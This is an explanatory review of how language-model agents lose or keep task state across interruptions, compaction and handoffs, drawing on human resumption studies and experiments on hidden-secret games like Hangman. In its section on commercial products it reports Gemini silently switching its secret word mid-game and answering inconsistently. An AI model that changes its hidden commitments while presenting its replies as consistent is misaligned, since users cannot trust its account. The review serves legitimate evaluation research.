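# Interruption and resumption in language-model agents: testing continuity, dependence on earlier state, and focus under distraction

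## What an interruption does to a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, carries out the actions the model selects, and feeds back the results. These agents write software and do research on the web, and one task can take many steps. An interruption is an event that breaks a run before its task is complete. For example, a server can fail, the user can ask for something else, the program can replace a history that has grown too long with a summary, or another model can take over. Resumption is the agent's return to the unfinished task. It has continuity when the agent keeps its goal, its place in the task, its earlier decisions and the work it has already done.

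A person who returns to work after a phone call has to remember what they were doing, but an agent may not need to, because the program can supply the whole history again in the model's input. So an agent that continues smoothly may have retained a lot or nothing at all, and an observer can't tell which from the smooth continuation.

### The agent loop

At the start of each turn of the loop, the program assembles the context, which is all the text (and any other input) that the model receives for one call: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and the record of the run so far. The model then samples an action. The program executes it, which may change the environment state, meaning the files, databases and web pages outside the model. The program then appends the action and its result to the record, and the next turn begins. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026)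 describes this growing context as the agent's working state because it holds observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals.

In symbols:

aₜ ~ P(a | cₜ; θ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ₊₁

The first line defines the action at step t as a draw from a probability distribution over actions, given the context cₜ and the model's weights θ, the numbers set by training. The second line adds the action and the returned result oₜ₊₁ to the context. Because the action is a draw, the same context can yield different actions on different calls, so one odd action after a break proves very little. The environment state does not appear in the first line, so a file on disk affects the next action only once a tool result has brought it into the context.

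A small coding task that Chen and colleagues take from a real run illustrates the loop. The user wants the agent to fix a bug by removing the calls to a function from one file, a.py, while keeping the calls in another, b.py. The steps might have run like this. On the first model call, the context holds little besides the request, and the model outputs a search for the function. The program appends the matches, some in a.py and some in b.py. On the second model call, the model opens a.py. On the third, it deletes the function calls there, which changes something outside the model, and the program appends a confirmation. The agent should next leave b.py alone and run the tests.

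Suppose the program stops before the fourth model call. If it has saved the full record and supplies it again, the model gets the same context it would have got without the interruption, so the distribution over next actions is the same. But if only the files survive, and a new run starts with a vague instruction to finish removing the function, the agent finds a.py clean and b.py still full of calls to it. The job looks half done, and the obvious next action is to remove the calls from b.py. That would be a mistake, because b.py was exempt and the exemption was recorded only in the lost text.

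The real run went wrong in a third way. The program had replaced the history with a summary that misstated the limited edit as an order to remove the function everywhere. The agent followed that order, the code broke, and the tests failed.

### What can survive the break

The model's weights normally survive, because nothing in an ordinary run alters them. They carry general skill, and they hold nothing about a.py.

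The transcript, the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results, survives an interruption if the program has saved it. It carries the most state and is the easiest to restore. Many models also produce reasoning text before they act. Some programs put this text back into later contexts, some drop it after each turn, and some keep it where the user can't see it. Hidden reasoning that continues to shape replies is one form of private state, which an agent needs to keep the same secret word throughout a guessing game. When the program drops reasoning text, the agent can lose a plan even though the transcript still records every action that followed from it.

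Notes are files or memory entries that an agent writes for later use. They survive a crash that destroys the transcript, but they have no effect on the agent until someone or something puts them back into a context. The same is true of the rest of the environment state. An edited file is evidence of work done, but as the a.py case shows, it is poor evidence of what the user wanted.

The last carrier is the prefix cache, and it causes more confusion than the others because it sounds like memory. When a language model processes a prompt, it computes a set of intermediate values (keys and values, in the jargon of the transformer architecture) for each token, that is, each word or word fragment. In the usual design these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next prompt opens with the same tokens, the server can store the values and reuse them, which saves time and money. Write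 the cache as K. Then K = g(c; θ): given the prompt and the weights, the cache is already determined. Conditioning on it as well changes nothing,

P(a | c, K; θ) = P(a | c; θ),

so a server that deletes the cache and recomputes it from the same prompt should get the same distribution, only later and at greater cost. A test can check this by clearing the cache and running the task again.

That result ordinarily holds, but recomputation can introduce small rounding differences. More seriously, the equality assumes that the cache matches the prompt. If a server kept stored values for text that the program had since deleted, the model would receive information missing from the visible prompt. Some systems also save memory by discarding or compressing part of the cache without changing the text. Chen and colleagues class this as a change in physical representation that leaves the agent's logical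 context whole. That classification is fair, but the model then computes from a degraded version of the text, and its outputs can change.

### Kinds of interruption

"Interruption" covers events that have rather little in common. They differ in which parts of the first equation change and in whether the old goal still applies.

| Kind | Context at the next call | Weights | The original goal |
|---|---|---|---|
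| Pause | The same | The same | Stands |
| Crash or failed call | May lack the latest result, or everything | The same | Stands |
| Inserted request | The old context plus a second task | The same | Stands, but waits |
| Changed instruction | The old context plus a correction | The same | Changes |
| Compaction | A shorter text in place of the history | The same | Stands |
| Handoff | Whatever record the next run receives | Often different | Stands |

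A pause is the mildest of these interruptions, and hardly affects the model if the transcript is saved. A crash is more serious because it can happen after an action has taken effect but before the program has appended the result to the transcript. A file may have changed or a payment may have gone out, but only the attempt is recorded. An agent that relies on the transcript will then repeat the action.

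Inserted requests and changed instructions both reach the model as new text from the user, but the agent should return to its original task only after an inserted request. Suppose the agent is editing a.py. If the user asks for the time in Tokyo, the agent should answer and then resume the edit. If the user says that b.py needs the edit instead, the agent should switch to b.py. A test that counts returning to the original task as success in both cases rewards the agent for ignoring the changed instruction.

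Unlike an interruption, a distractor is input that gives the agent no good reason to change what it is doing. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (Anderson, Hübener and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for people, who are meant to ignore a distraction, whereas an interruption presents a second task that takes up mental resources. The survey also quotes a definition from psychology in which an interruption includes a failure to resume the work where it stopped. That definition is unsuitable here because a test needs to find out whether the agent resumes where it stopped.

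Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter text, usually a summary, during a run. Programs do it partly because models accept only so much text, but mostly because accuracy falls as the context grows, even when everything relevant is still in it. Chen and colleagues cite reported drops of 14 to 85 per cent. They also cite advice from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to compact some workloads at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. At those thresholds, compaction repeatedly interrupts an agent on a long task, and its user may never notice.

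Keeping the history in an external store and retrieving pieces on demand preserves the original, though retrieval can miss things. Compaction replaces the history with a summary, which the agent then treats as the full history. The summarizer, usually also a language model, has to predict what the agent will need. Nothing flags a wrong prediction, because every later step is consistent with the faulty summary. In the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, roughly 90 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one, an agent looking for a first name shared by two people had three candidates. The summary listed two as awaiting verification but left out the correct answer, Tom, and the agent never checked it.

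The proposed remedy is to keep the agent working from the original history while the summary is being written, then have a judge model compare the summary with the steps the agent actually took. Accuracy rose by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction on coding and web-browsing tasks with two fairly small models. The method's standard is called sufficiency. A summary is sufficient if an agent continuing from it acts as it would have with the full history. This is close to what continuity ought to mean, and it usefully focuses on behaviour, but it is an imperfect standard. The agent with the full history can also be wrong, because long contexts reduce accuracy, and two samples from the same distribution can differ without either being a mistake.

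A handoff passes an unfinished task, with some record of it, to another run or another model. The record may be the same summary that compaction would have produced. But a new model has different weights, and often different tools and standing instructions, so the same text can lead to a different next action. If the second agent goes wrong, the cause may be the record or the agent itself, and changing both at once makes it impossible to tell which.

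### Why waiting by itself does nothing

The model's distribution over actions, P(a | c; θ), depends on the context c and the parameters θ, but not on elapsed time. Between calls the model performs no computation on the task, so it makes no progress on a.py and loses no information about it. Given the same context, the distribution is the same whether the next call comes after one second or a month.

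Delays do matter in practice, for reasons outside the model. A colleague may edit b.py over the weekend, a login may expire, a price may change, or a web page may disappear. The program may change the context by inserting the current date. The provider may put a new version of the model behind the same name, which changes θ. The prefix cache may expire, which makes the next call slower and more expensive. If an experimenter varies the length of a pause and finds an effect, they should look for the cause in the files, the timestamps and the version of the model, because the model's memory doesn't fade during a pause.

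If an agent resumes after a month and its context contains no date, it has no sign that a month has passed. It will treat a test result from the old transcript as current. In this case, restoring the context perfectly causes the error, and a better agent takes a step or two to check the files before it continues.

### The human research

The measures that researchers might use on agents come mostly from experiments on people, and in people time alone does a great deal. The leading account is the memory-for-goals theory. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, set out to explain how people suspend a goal and pick it up again without supposing a special store for goals. Earlier models of the mind had often assumed such a store, a stack in which unfinished goals wait in perfect order. Altmann and Trafton treat a goal as an ordinary memory with a level of activation, and the most active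 goal directs behaviour. Activation follows

m = ln(n / √T),

where n is the number of times a person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it. Suppose someone spends two seconds fixing a goal in mind, at ten samplings a second. Then n is 20, and with T in seconds, m is about 2.6. If the person then attends to something else for a minute, T is 62 and m has dropped to about 0.9.

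Meanwhile other goals have formed and may be more active. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level. A suspended goal that has fallen below this level can direct behaviour again only with a cue that the person linked to it before the interruption. Altmann and Trafton tested the theory by simulating people's times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a large disk requires first moving the smaller ones on top of it, so unfinished goals accumulate. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the theory to actions that a person intends to carry out later.

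The standard measure in this field is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the old task. The largest data set here comes from Altmann and Trafton (2007), *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*. They had 375 students play a computer game about deploying tanks, and occasionally replaced the screen with an unrelated radar task for 30 to 45 seconds. The game then resumed exactly where the player had left it. Over 13,377 interruptions, the first response was the slowest, and response times fell along a smooth curve for about ten responses, or some 15 seconds. In total, an interruption slowed players by four or five seconds.

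They propose that each remembered piece of the task helps to retrieve the next. With the average values they fitted to the second 20-minute block, the formula gives about 4.0 seconds for the first response, 2.4 for the second and 1.9 for the third, levelling out near 1.4. The model fits the curve well, though they acknowledge that a general warming-up effect might also explain it. Four more seconds of warning before the interruption saved only about one second afterwards. Leaving the game visible during the warning gave no reliable benefit over a dark screen, which is a little hard to reconcile with a theory that relies heavily on cues.

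Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume a task after longer interruptions, up to a minute, and after more demanding ones. This fits the idea that goals decay unless people can rehearse them. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in another laboratory and with a different puzzle, also found that people resumed more slowly when a goal had been suspended for longer or the interruption was more complex.

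Popular accounts often mention two much older effects. The Zeigarnik effect, from 1927, is the claim that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. The Ovsiankina effect, from 1928, is the tendency to return to an unfinished task unprompted. In 2025 Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, pooled 59 publications on these effects. The Zeigarnik effect did not hold up, as the ratio of interrupted to completed tasks recalled was 0.99 across 38 publications. Part of the original result came from Zeigarnik's method of computing a ratio for each person and then averaging the ratios, which inflates the figure. For example, if one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four and eight, the average ratio is 1.25 although the totals are equal.

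The Ovsiankina effect had stronger support, with people resuming interrupted tasks about 67 per cent of the time across 21 publications. Ghibellini and Meier rightly warn against reading this as an absolute figure, because single studies range from 36 to 100 per cent and their methods differ considerably. Some experimenters left the room and watched what people did, while others gave people new tasks and measured how hard they resisted. Ghibellini and Meier also compare the figure with a chance rate of 50 per cent, but it's not clear why a person alone with a half-finished puzzle should resume it half the time by chance.

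One study in their review deserves attention despite its weaknesses. In 1969 Malerstein interrupted people in the middle of a puzzle, including patients with severe amnesia from Korsakoff's syndrome. Some of these patients went back to the puzzle although they did not recall it, so resuming a task does not show that a person remembers it. Seeing the unfinished puzzle could well have been enough to prompt them. They may also just have been bored, since they had twenty minutes to fill, and the experimenter admitted that his own manner may have influenced them.

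### Which measures carry over to agents

Of the measures used in human studies, errors on return carry over best to agents. Altmann and Trafton describe proper resumption as starting again at the right step, with no redundant actions and no skipped ones, and the same definition works for an agent. We can check whether it redid the edit to a.py, skipped the tests or touched b.py without a theory of what goes on inside the model. The human literature has less on errors than one would like. In the tank game, errors proved hard to define, so the experiment measured only time. Errors are often easier to identify with agents, because the program logs every action and a test suite can check the result.

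The measure of extra actions also carries over to agents. It counts the steps an interrupted run takes beyond a matched control run of the same task without the interruption. Not every extra step is wasted, since rereading b.py after a weekend is sensible if a colleague might have changed it. Freezing the environment during the interruption, as Altmann and Trafton froze their game, rules out such changes. The first few actions after an interruption deserve the closest look, because when compaction led agents astray in the runs of Chen and colleagues, the first visible deviation came within three steps in 88 per cent of coding cases and within two steps in every web-browsing case.

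Delays in seconds are not directly comparable between people and agents. An agent's time to its first action depends on the length of the prompt, the load on the server and whether the prefix cache has expired. A slow first action could therefore result from an expired cache entry, and it does not measure the effort needed to recover a train of thought. A model's memory also does not decay gradually while the model isn't running. The nearest equivalent is the text that accumulates during the interruption, because a longer context can lower accuracy. Experimenters who want to lengthen an agent's interruption should therefore add more tokens rather than wait longer.

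Even among people, speed and accuracy in resuming a task can vary separately. In *Souffleur*, Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) interrupted 48 people's spoken conversations with a language model by having a short game take over the phone. They recorded how soon people spoke again and whether their first words continued the earlier conversation. People who saw a short list of topics did not do reliably better than people who saw a plain transcript. However, almost everyone in both groups returned to the right topic, which left little room for either display to look better, and the study could detect only large differences. An agent test in which every run returns to the right file would likewise leave little room to show a difference between conditions.

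Cues can be used to test agents as they are used to test people, but a positive result means something different. According to the memory-for-goals theory, a cue helps a person retrieve a goal already in memory, and a cue with no prior link to the goal has no effect. For an agent, the cue is additional context and may itself contain the information being tested. A note with the instruction to leave b.py alone will work even for a run that has lost its whole history. It will also work for a new agent, so only a comparison between the two can show whether the interrupted run retained anything besides the note.

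## Stored state and state rebuilt from the prompt

An agent that seems to remember something may have stored it where the user can't see it, reread it in the context, or worked out the same answer again from the same text. Hangman is a good way to tell these apart because the host has to stick to a word that the player can't see.

Suppose a language model hosts a word-guessing game with a dictionary of four words: bark, lamp, bone and milk. It says it has thought of a word and prints four blanks. The player guesses A, and the host puts an A in the second place. That rules out bone and milk, but bark and lamp both still fit. The player then guesses M, and the host puts it in the third place. When the player asks for the word, the host replies "lamp".

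These replies could have come about in several ways. The program may have saved the word in a private note and supplied the note at every turn. The model may have revealed the word in an early reply and read it there later. It may have derived "lamp" from the opening message each time it needed a word. Or it may have had no word until the end, made up its answer about the M, and then named the only word that still fitted.

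The private note, like any other, works only through the context, so "private" means only that the player can't see it.

### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a host without private memory cannot play the game properly, and they offer a proof. It starts from two definitions. A public-only chat agent draws each reply from a distribution that depends on the visible dialogue and nothing else:

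yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's latest message and Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before it. This is the agent loop when the user can see everything in the context.

In a private-state interactive task, the assistant first chooses a secret s from a domain D. In each round t, it must then give the reply R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where R is a fixed rule. In Hangman, D is the dictionary, and the rule fills in the guessed letter wherever it occurs in the secret word.

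Baldelli and colleagues want two things from the assistant. One is hidden-state consistency, which means that for some fixed secret every reply matches the rule. The other is public underdetermination, which means that until the rules of the task pin the secret down, at least one other member of D still fits the dialogue. The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both. With bark and lamp, the proof runs as follows:

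1. At some round, at least two secrets fit the dialogue.
2. Some next message calls for different replies under the two secrets. A guess of M does.
3. A consistent host must place the M if its secret is lamp, and must report that there is no M if its secret is bark.
4. A public-only host draws its reply from the same distribution in both cases, because the dialogue is the same.
5. One distribution can't produce both replies with certainty, so the host fails for at least one of the secrets.

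The second step holds in Hangman, because two different words of the same length differ in at least one position and the player can guess a letter from that position. It doesn't hold for every rule the definition allows, because two illnesses might have exactly the same symptoms, though a request to reveal the secret would distinguish them. Answering at random doesn't solve the host's problem either, because a host that tosses a coin over the M will be wrong half the time.

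### A host that always picks the same word

Suppose a host stores nothing, but at every turn recomputes "lamp" from the opening message by a fixed procedure and replies as the rules require for that word. The opening message is part of the dialogue, so each reply depends only on the dialogue, and the host is a public-only agent. Its replies match one fixed secret in every round, so it has hidden-state consistency. After the guess of A, "bark" still fits the clues, so the host also has public underdetermination. It is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

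The proof fails because it compares a game in which the secret is "lamp" with a game that has identical dialogue but the secret "bark", and the second game never occurs with this host. The definition of consistency also requires only that the replies match *some* secret, whereas the proof concludes that consistency must fail *for* some secret. That failure would matter only if the host had to be able to play every secret.

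The repair is to assume that the secret can vary while the dialogue stays the same. Suppose that, given the dialogue so far, the secret is lamp with probability p and bark with probability 1 − p. A host that sees only the dialogue places the M with some probability q, whichever word is the secret. Its chance of replying correctly is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ≤ max(p, 1 − p),

and this is below 1 unless p is 0 or 1. So a public-only host can be perfectly consistent only if the dialogue, together with the host's own procedure, already settles the secret. For the host that always derives lamp, p is 1, even though the rules of Hangman leave bark open.

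The theorem is correct with that assumption added. Baldelli and colleagues probably intended it, since they describe the secret as privately chosen, and a choice arguably must be one that could have turned out differently. But their formal conditions apply only to replies, and you can't tell from the replies in a single game whether the word was chosen or derived.

The host that always derives "lamp" would still be a poor opponent. Anyone who played it twice would win the second game immediately, and anyone with access to the same model could find the word by running the same procedure. The program could hide the repetition by adding the date to the opening message, since the derived word might then change from day to day, and the host would still store nothing.

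Real models come close to this. Baldelli and colleagues tallied the words that models revealed and found that each model had strong favourites. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most extreme and favoured "planet", while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python". When asked to invent a patient with a hidden illness, GPT-OSS 120B tended to choose sarcoidosis. These runs used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Baldelli and colleagues note that at a temperature of zero, a fixed prompt would yield the same secret every time.

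### Forking the game

Baldelli and colleagues test hosts in practice by forking the conversation. A scripted player opens with a fixed message that sets out the rules and then guesses letters. After four turns, the experimenters copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask the host to reveal its word. In each of the others, they ask whether the word is a particular candidate and demand a yes or no. The five candidates all fit the clues so far, and one is the revealed word. The host passes if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects the other four.

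If the host has already given the word away in the visible dialogue, the run counts as leakage. The remaining failures fall into three classes. In *over-confirmation*, a host that reveals "lamp" confirms both "lamp" and "bark". In *state substitution*, it denies "lamp" and confirms "bark". In *all denial*, it rejects every candidate, including the word it revealed in the other branch.

A second task replaces the word with a medical condition. The agent plays a patient, the scripted player asks about symptoms, and the candidates are conditions that fit the answers. Baldelli and colleagues chose the task because medical students might practise diagnosis this way, and a patient whose illness changes halfway through would spoil the exercise without anyone noticing.

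They ran 50 games for each combination of method, task and model, using the two GPT-OSS models and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. The table gives the percentage of games that the host passed. Model names show the number of parameters in billions.

| What the host receives besides the dialogue | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B | Diagnosis: GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
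|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Retrieved memories (best of four systems) | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 50 | 20 | 28 |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| A private note that the model rewrites when it chooses | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| A private note that the program has rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

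In Hangman, plain models passed between 2 and 12 per cent of games, which is about what guessing would give. A host that said yes at random one time in five would pass 0.2 × 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 8 per cent. Models that retained their reasoning passed between 82 and 98 per cent. Models with notes did nearly as well or better when the program forced an update after each turn, except for the smallest model. The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, while retained reasoning took about ten times as much text. In a check with GPT-OSS 120B, moving the fork to the second, sixth or eighth turn changed the results little.

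The low scores of the plain models show that these models don't derive their secrets reliably. Baldelli and colleagues are a little hasty in treating the scores as confirmation of their theorem, because a host with no memory would have scored 100 per cent if it had reliably derived the same word in every branch. The fork can expose a host with no fixed word, but it can't distinguish a host that stored its word from one that rebuilt it.

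The diagnosis results suggest that some rebuilding happens. With GPT-OSS 120B, the retrieval system Mem0 passed 50 per cent of games, close to the 54 per cent for retained reasoning and far above the guessing rate. Yet Mem0 is supposed to store only what the dialogue contains, and any game in which the dialogue named the illness counted as a failure. The model's tendency to choose sarcoidosis is a plausible explanation, because a model that chooses the same illness in most branches will often look consistent. Baldelli and colleagues write that the retrieval systems did no better than plain models, which is fair for Hangman but not for Mem0 with GPT-OSS 120B on the diagnosis task.

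The retrieval systems failed partly because they worked from the conversation and could not read the model's private reasoning. The procedure that updates the private notes after every turn can read the reasoning for that turn. In a sample game, Mem0's memory recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H and had six lives, but it had no entry for the secret word. The private note in a comparable game began with the host's plan and listed the secret word, "planet", and the letters guessed so far. The comparison between "retrieval" and "state" therefore varies what the memory was allowed to record as well as how it was organised, and a retrieval system that could read the reasoning might have done much better.

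Qwen3 32B scored only 16 per cent in the diagnosis task even with retained reasoning, so its low scores need a separate explanation. The model tended to name the illness in its visible replies. This was poor play, not forgetting, because the model could still read the name in the transcript.

In November 2025 Baldelli and colleagues also played a short game with each of three commercial products, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's game was the most informative because Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as GALAXY. When the player asked about the letter A, the next summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. ChatGPT and Claude also played along, and when the player pressed them, all three products replied that they had no stored word. These replies are weaker evidence than the two summaries because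 the player's question strongly suggested that answer.

### Guessing numbers

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game for a more exact test. They told 17 models to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it. After a scripted acknowledgement that the model had done so, they asked whether the number was, for example, 4. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers.

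Suppose a model really has settled on a number x before it sees the question, and answers truthfully. Then it says yes only when the question names x, and the probabilities of a yes must add up to one:

Σᵢ P(yes | i) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵢ 1[i = x] = 1

The inner sum is one because exactly one of the ten questions names x. The identity holds even if the model picks some numbers more often than others.

Eleven of the 17 models had sums below 0.05. They said no to almost every guess, as if the number they had thought of were not between 1 and 10. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.64 and o3-mini 0.205. One model's sum is reported as −0.005, which can't be right because frequencies can't be negative. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely each guess was to be correct, and with ten numbers "no" is usually the more likely answer. That can't fully explain the results,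 because an August 2024 version of GPT-4o also had a sum of zero when the range was just 1 to 2.

The same version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 on the range from 1 to 10, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 0.98. Neither score shows that the model held a number. At a low temperature, GPT-4o said yes to seven in 89.5 per cent of trials, to six in 8.5 per cent and to almost no other number, and these rates add up to a score of 0.985. A model can get that score by treating seven as the natural answer whenever someone asks. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, GPT-4o's score rose to 2.18 for three numbers and fell to 0.08 for twenty, so its good score at ten looks like luck.

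A sum of one also can't show whether the model held a number from the opening or worked one out after the question. Every trial opens with the same instruction and acknowledgement, and the model samples nothing of its own until after the question. If it formed a number while processing the opening, it would form the same number in all 200 trials, apart from rounding differences. It would then say yes to that number and no to the rest, but a model that formed no number beforehand could give the same answers if it always said yes to seven and no to everything else. A sum far from one is still good evidence against a fixed number.

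The second experiment was a version of Twenty Questions with up to 250 questions. The model had to think of an object and compare it with others in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A contradiction occurred when no object on the list could fit all the model's answers, for instance if they made the object both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. The larger GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions and finished 13.5 per cent of games without a contradiction.

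Huang and colleagues blame the lack of an internally held object, but that can account for only part of the failure. In their own control, they told GPT-4o at every step which object to use and gave it the correct rankings, yet it finished only 27.5 per cent of games without contradicting itself. The model therefore has some other problem, perhaps with the comparisons themselves or with the long prompt.

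In the third experiment, the model had to perform a mathematical magic trick on four numbers it had supposedly thought of. The trick doubles the sequence, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, and then shuffles it so that the first and last numbers are the same. The model sets the first number aside, and after several more removals, the only number left always matches it. Most models that answered directly got matching numbers in under 6 per cent of 150 trials, and the best of them, LLaMA 3.1 405B, did so in 26 per cent. Among the models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini reached 96.7 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 100 per cent.

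But the trick works for any four numbers, so a reasoning model can ignore the request to think of numbers, wait for the final question, then pick four in its hidden reasoning and run through all the steps. Huang and colleagues make much the same point and call this a bypass. GPT-4.1 often declined to play because nobody had given it any numbers. Huang and colleagues count this as an error, though it was arguably the most accurate reply in the experiment.

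### When the program returns the reasoning

These failures depend on the program discarding the model's private reasoning after each reply, along with any word the model chose there. Many chat systems did this, though developers have since begun to change it. According to an August 2025 copy of Anthropic's documentation, developers could omit the reasoning from previous turns or let the system strip it, except when the model was using tools.

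More recent interfaces can carry the reasoning forward. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving the model access to its previous reasoning. A post in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* quotes OpenAI's specification, which instructs developers who manage the context themselves to include reasoning items in later turns. Anthropic's preserved thinking scheme keeps reasoning blocks consistent through a conversation. It applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for every account, but to Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Two developers testing the same model may therefore be using systems that handle earlier reasoning differently.

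A host that receives its old reasoning is no longer a public-only agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the host settled on "lamp" in its reasoning on the first turn, it can read the word there on the fifth. The word can also vary independently of the visible dialogue, because the model sampled it in text that the player never saw. This meets the repaired theorem's necessary condition for a consistent host. The closest evidence on how well giving the host its old reasoning works is the row for earlier reasoning in the table above.

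This is still re-prompting, and sometimes the reasoning itself passes through the user's program in a form that the program can't read. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, part of a specification for such interfaces, describes an option that returns encrypted reasoning so that it can be restored later. If the program drops the encrypted block, the host loses its word, though the visible transcript looks complete. Sending the block back may not be enough either. According to a passage of OpenAI's guide quoted in a forum comment by kiratp, who claims to work on AI at Microsoft, OpenAI's systems ignore reasoning items that aren't relevant to the developer's functions. If that is right, an experimenter can return the reasoning and still not know whether the model received it.

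### Holding a concept during another task

The evidence above comes from models' replies. Researchers also study activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes text, and there they do find something that looks like holding information in mind.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write out a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums. He obtained an activation pattern for the word by recording a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracting the average for other words. He then measured how strongly this pattern appeared while the model wrote the sentence. The pattern was clearly present when the model was told to think about the word, and weaker, though usually still above the baseline, when it was told *not* to. In Claude Opus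 4.1 the pattern faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text, while in the older Claude 3 models it persisted through the final layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) goes further by detecting a calculation while the model performs another task. Its method estimates how much a given activation tends to raise the chance that a model will produce each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", before the final layers shifted to the next piece of the word being copied. Without such an instruction, target concepts appeared at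 a rate of about zero.

The number seven appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the model did more than repeat a word it had read. But the instruction stayed in the context, so the model could return to it at every token. Lindsey suggests that his own result arose in a similar way, with parts of the network repeatedly carrying the target word forward from the instruction. Hosting Hangman requires more, because the host has to keep a word that no instruction names.

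Another experiment by Lindsey is closer to the Hangman case because it tests whether a later turn uses something computed in an earlier one. He gave the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked on the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied that the word was an accident. He then repeated the exchange, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations over the original sentence, before the forced reply. This time the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a random other word did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the forced reply.

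The later answer changed when the pattern was added, even though the text was the same. So the model judged the word using values it had computed at earlier positions, as well as by rereading the text. In that sense, internal state lasts from one turn to the next within a run. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

But the experimenter inserted that pattern. In ordinary use, the model's weights and the text up to each position determine the activations there, just as they determine the contents of the prefix cache. A model might well form "lamp" while it reads the opening message and use that result on later turns. It would then be like the host that always derives the same word, except that it would derive the word only once. Apart from rounding differences, it can't hold "lamp" in one game and "bark" in another after exactly the same text. To do that it would have to sample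 something, and whatever it samples becomes part of the text.

*Verbalizable Representations* contains a small example of such a derived word. The experimenters told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and forced its reply to begin by claiming that it had detected one. Its most likely next word was "elephant", although nobody had planted anything. The readout had already shown "elephant" at a comma in the user's message. When the experimenters planted "lightning" across that message, the model usually reported lightning, and only at the point where its reply named the thought. So a concept formed while the model reads the prompt can shape a later answer without appearing in the text before it. But the same prompt would produce "elephant" again on a fresh server with no stored state from the first run.

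State held within a run therefore may not survive a restart. The same model can recompute its activations from the full context, including any private reasoning, but it loses whatever depended on missing text, no matter how strongly the activations had encoded it. After a handoff, a different model may choose a different word even when given the full visible dialogue. GPT-OSS 120B tends to pick "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B tends to pick "python", and both words fit six blanks starting with P. If the host were switched from one model to the other at that point, its word could change without contradicting any clue, unless someone had written the word down.

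## Resuming after a stop or a failure

An agent can lose its whole context and still finish the task. Suppose the program crashes just after the agent has removed the function calls from a.py. The transcript is lost, and the program starts a new run from the user's original request. The new run searches for the function, finds nothing to remove in a.py, leaves b.py alone because the request exempts it, runs the tests and reports success. The user gets the right result and never hears about the crash. The second run started the task over instead of continuing the first run, which did no harm only because removing calls that are already gone changes nothing. If the task had included emailing a customer, the customer might have received two emails.

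### Scoring continuity in parts

A test that checks only the finished files gives this run full marks. The test has to score each part of continuity separately to detect that the agent started over instead of resuming.

| Part of continuity | What to ask about the a.py task | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps the goal | Does it still leave b.py alone? | Actions after the stop |
| It finds its place | Does it go straight to the tests? | First new action, against a matched control |
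| It keeps earlier decisions | Does it still ignore a test that it had found to be broken from the start? | Choices before and after the stop |
| It doesn't repeat finished actions | Does it edit a.py again? | A log of effects that covers both runs |
| It completes the task | Do the right files change and the tests pass? | The benchmark's own checker |

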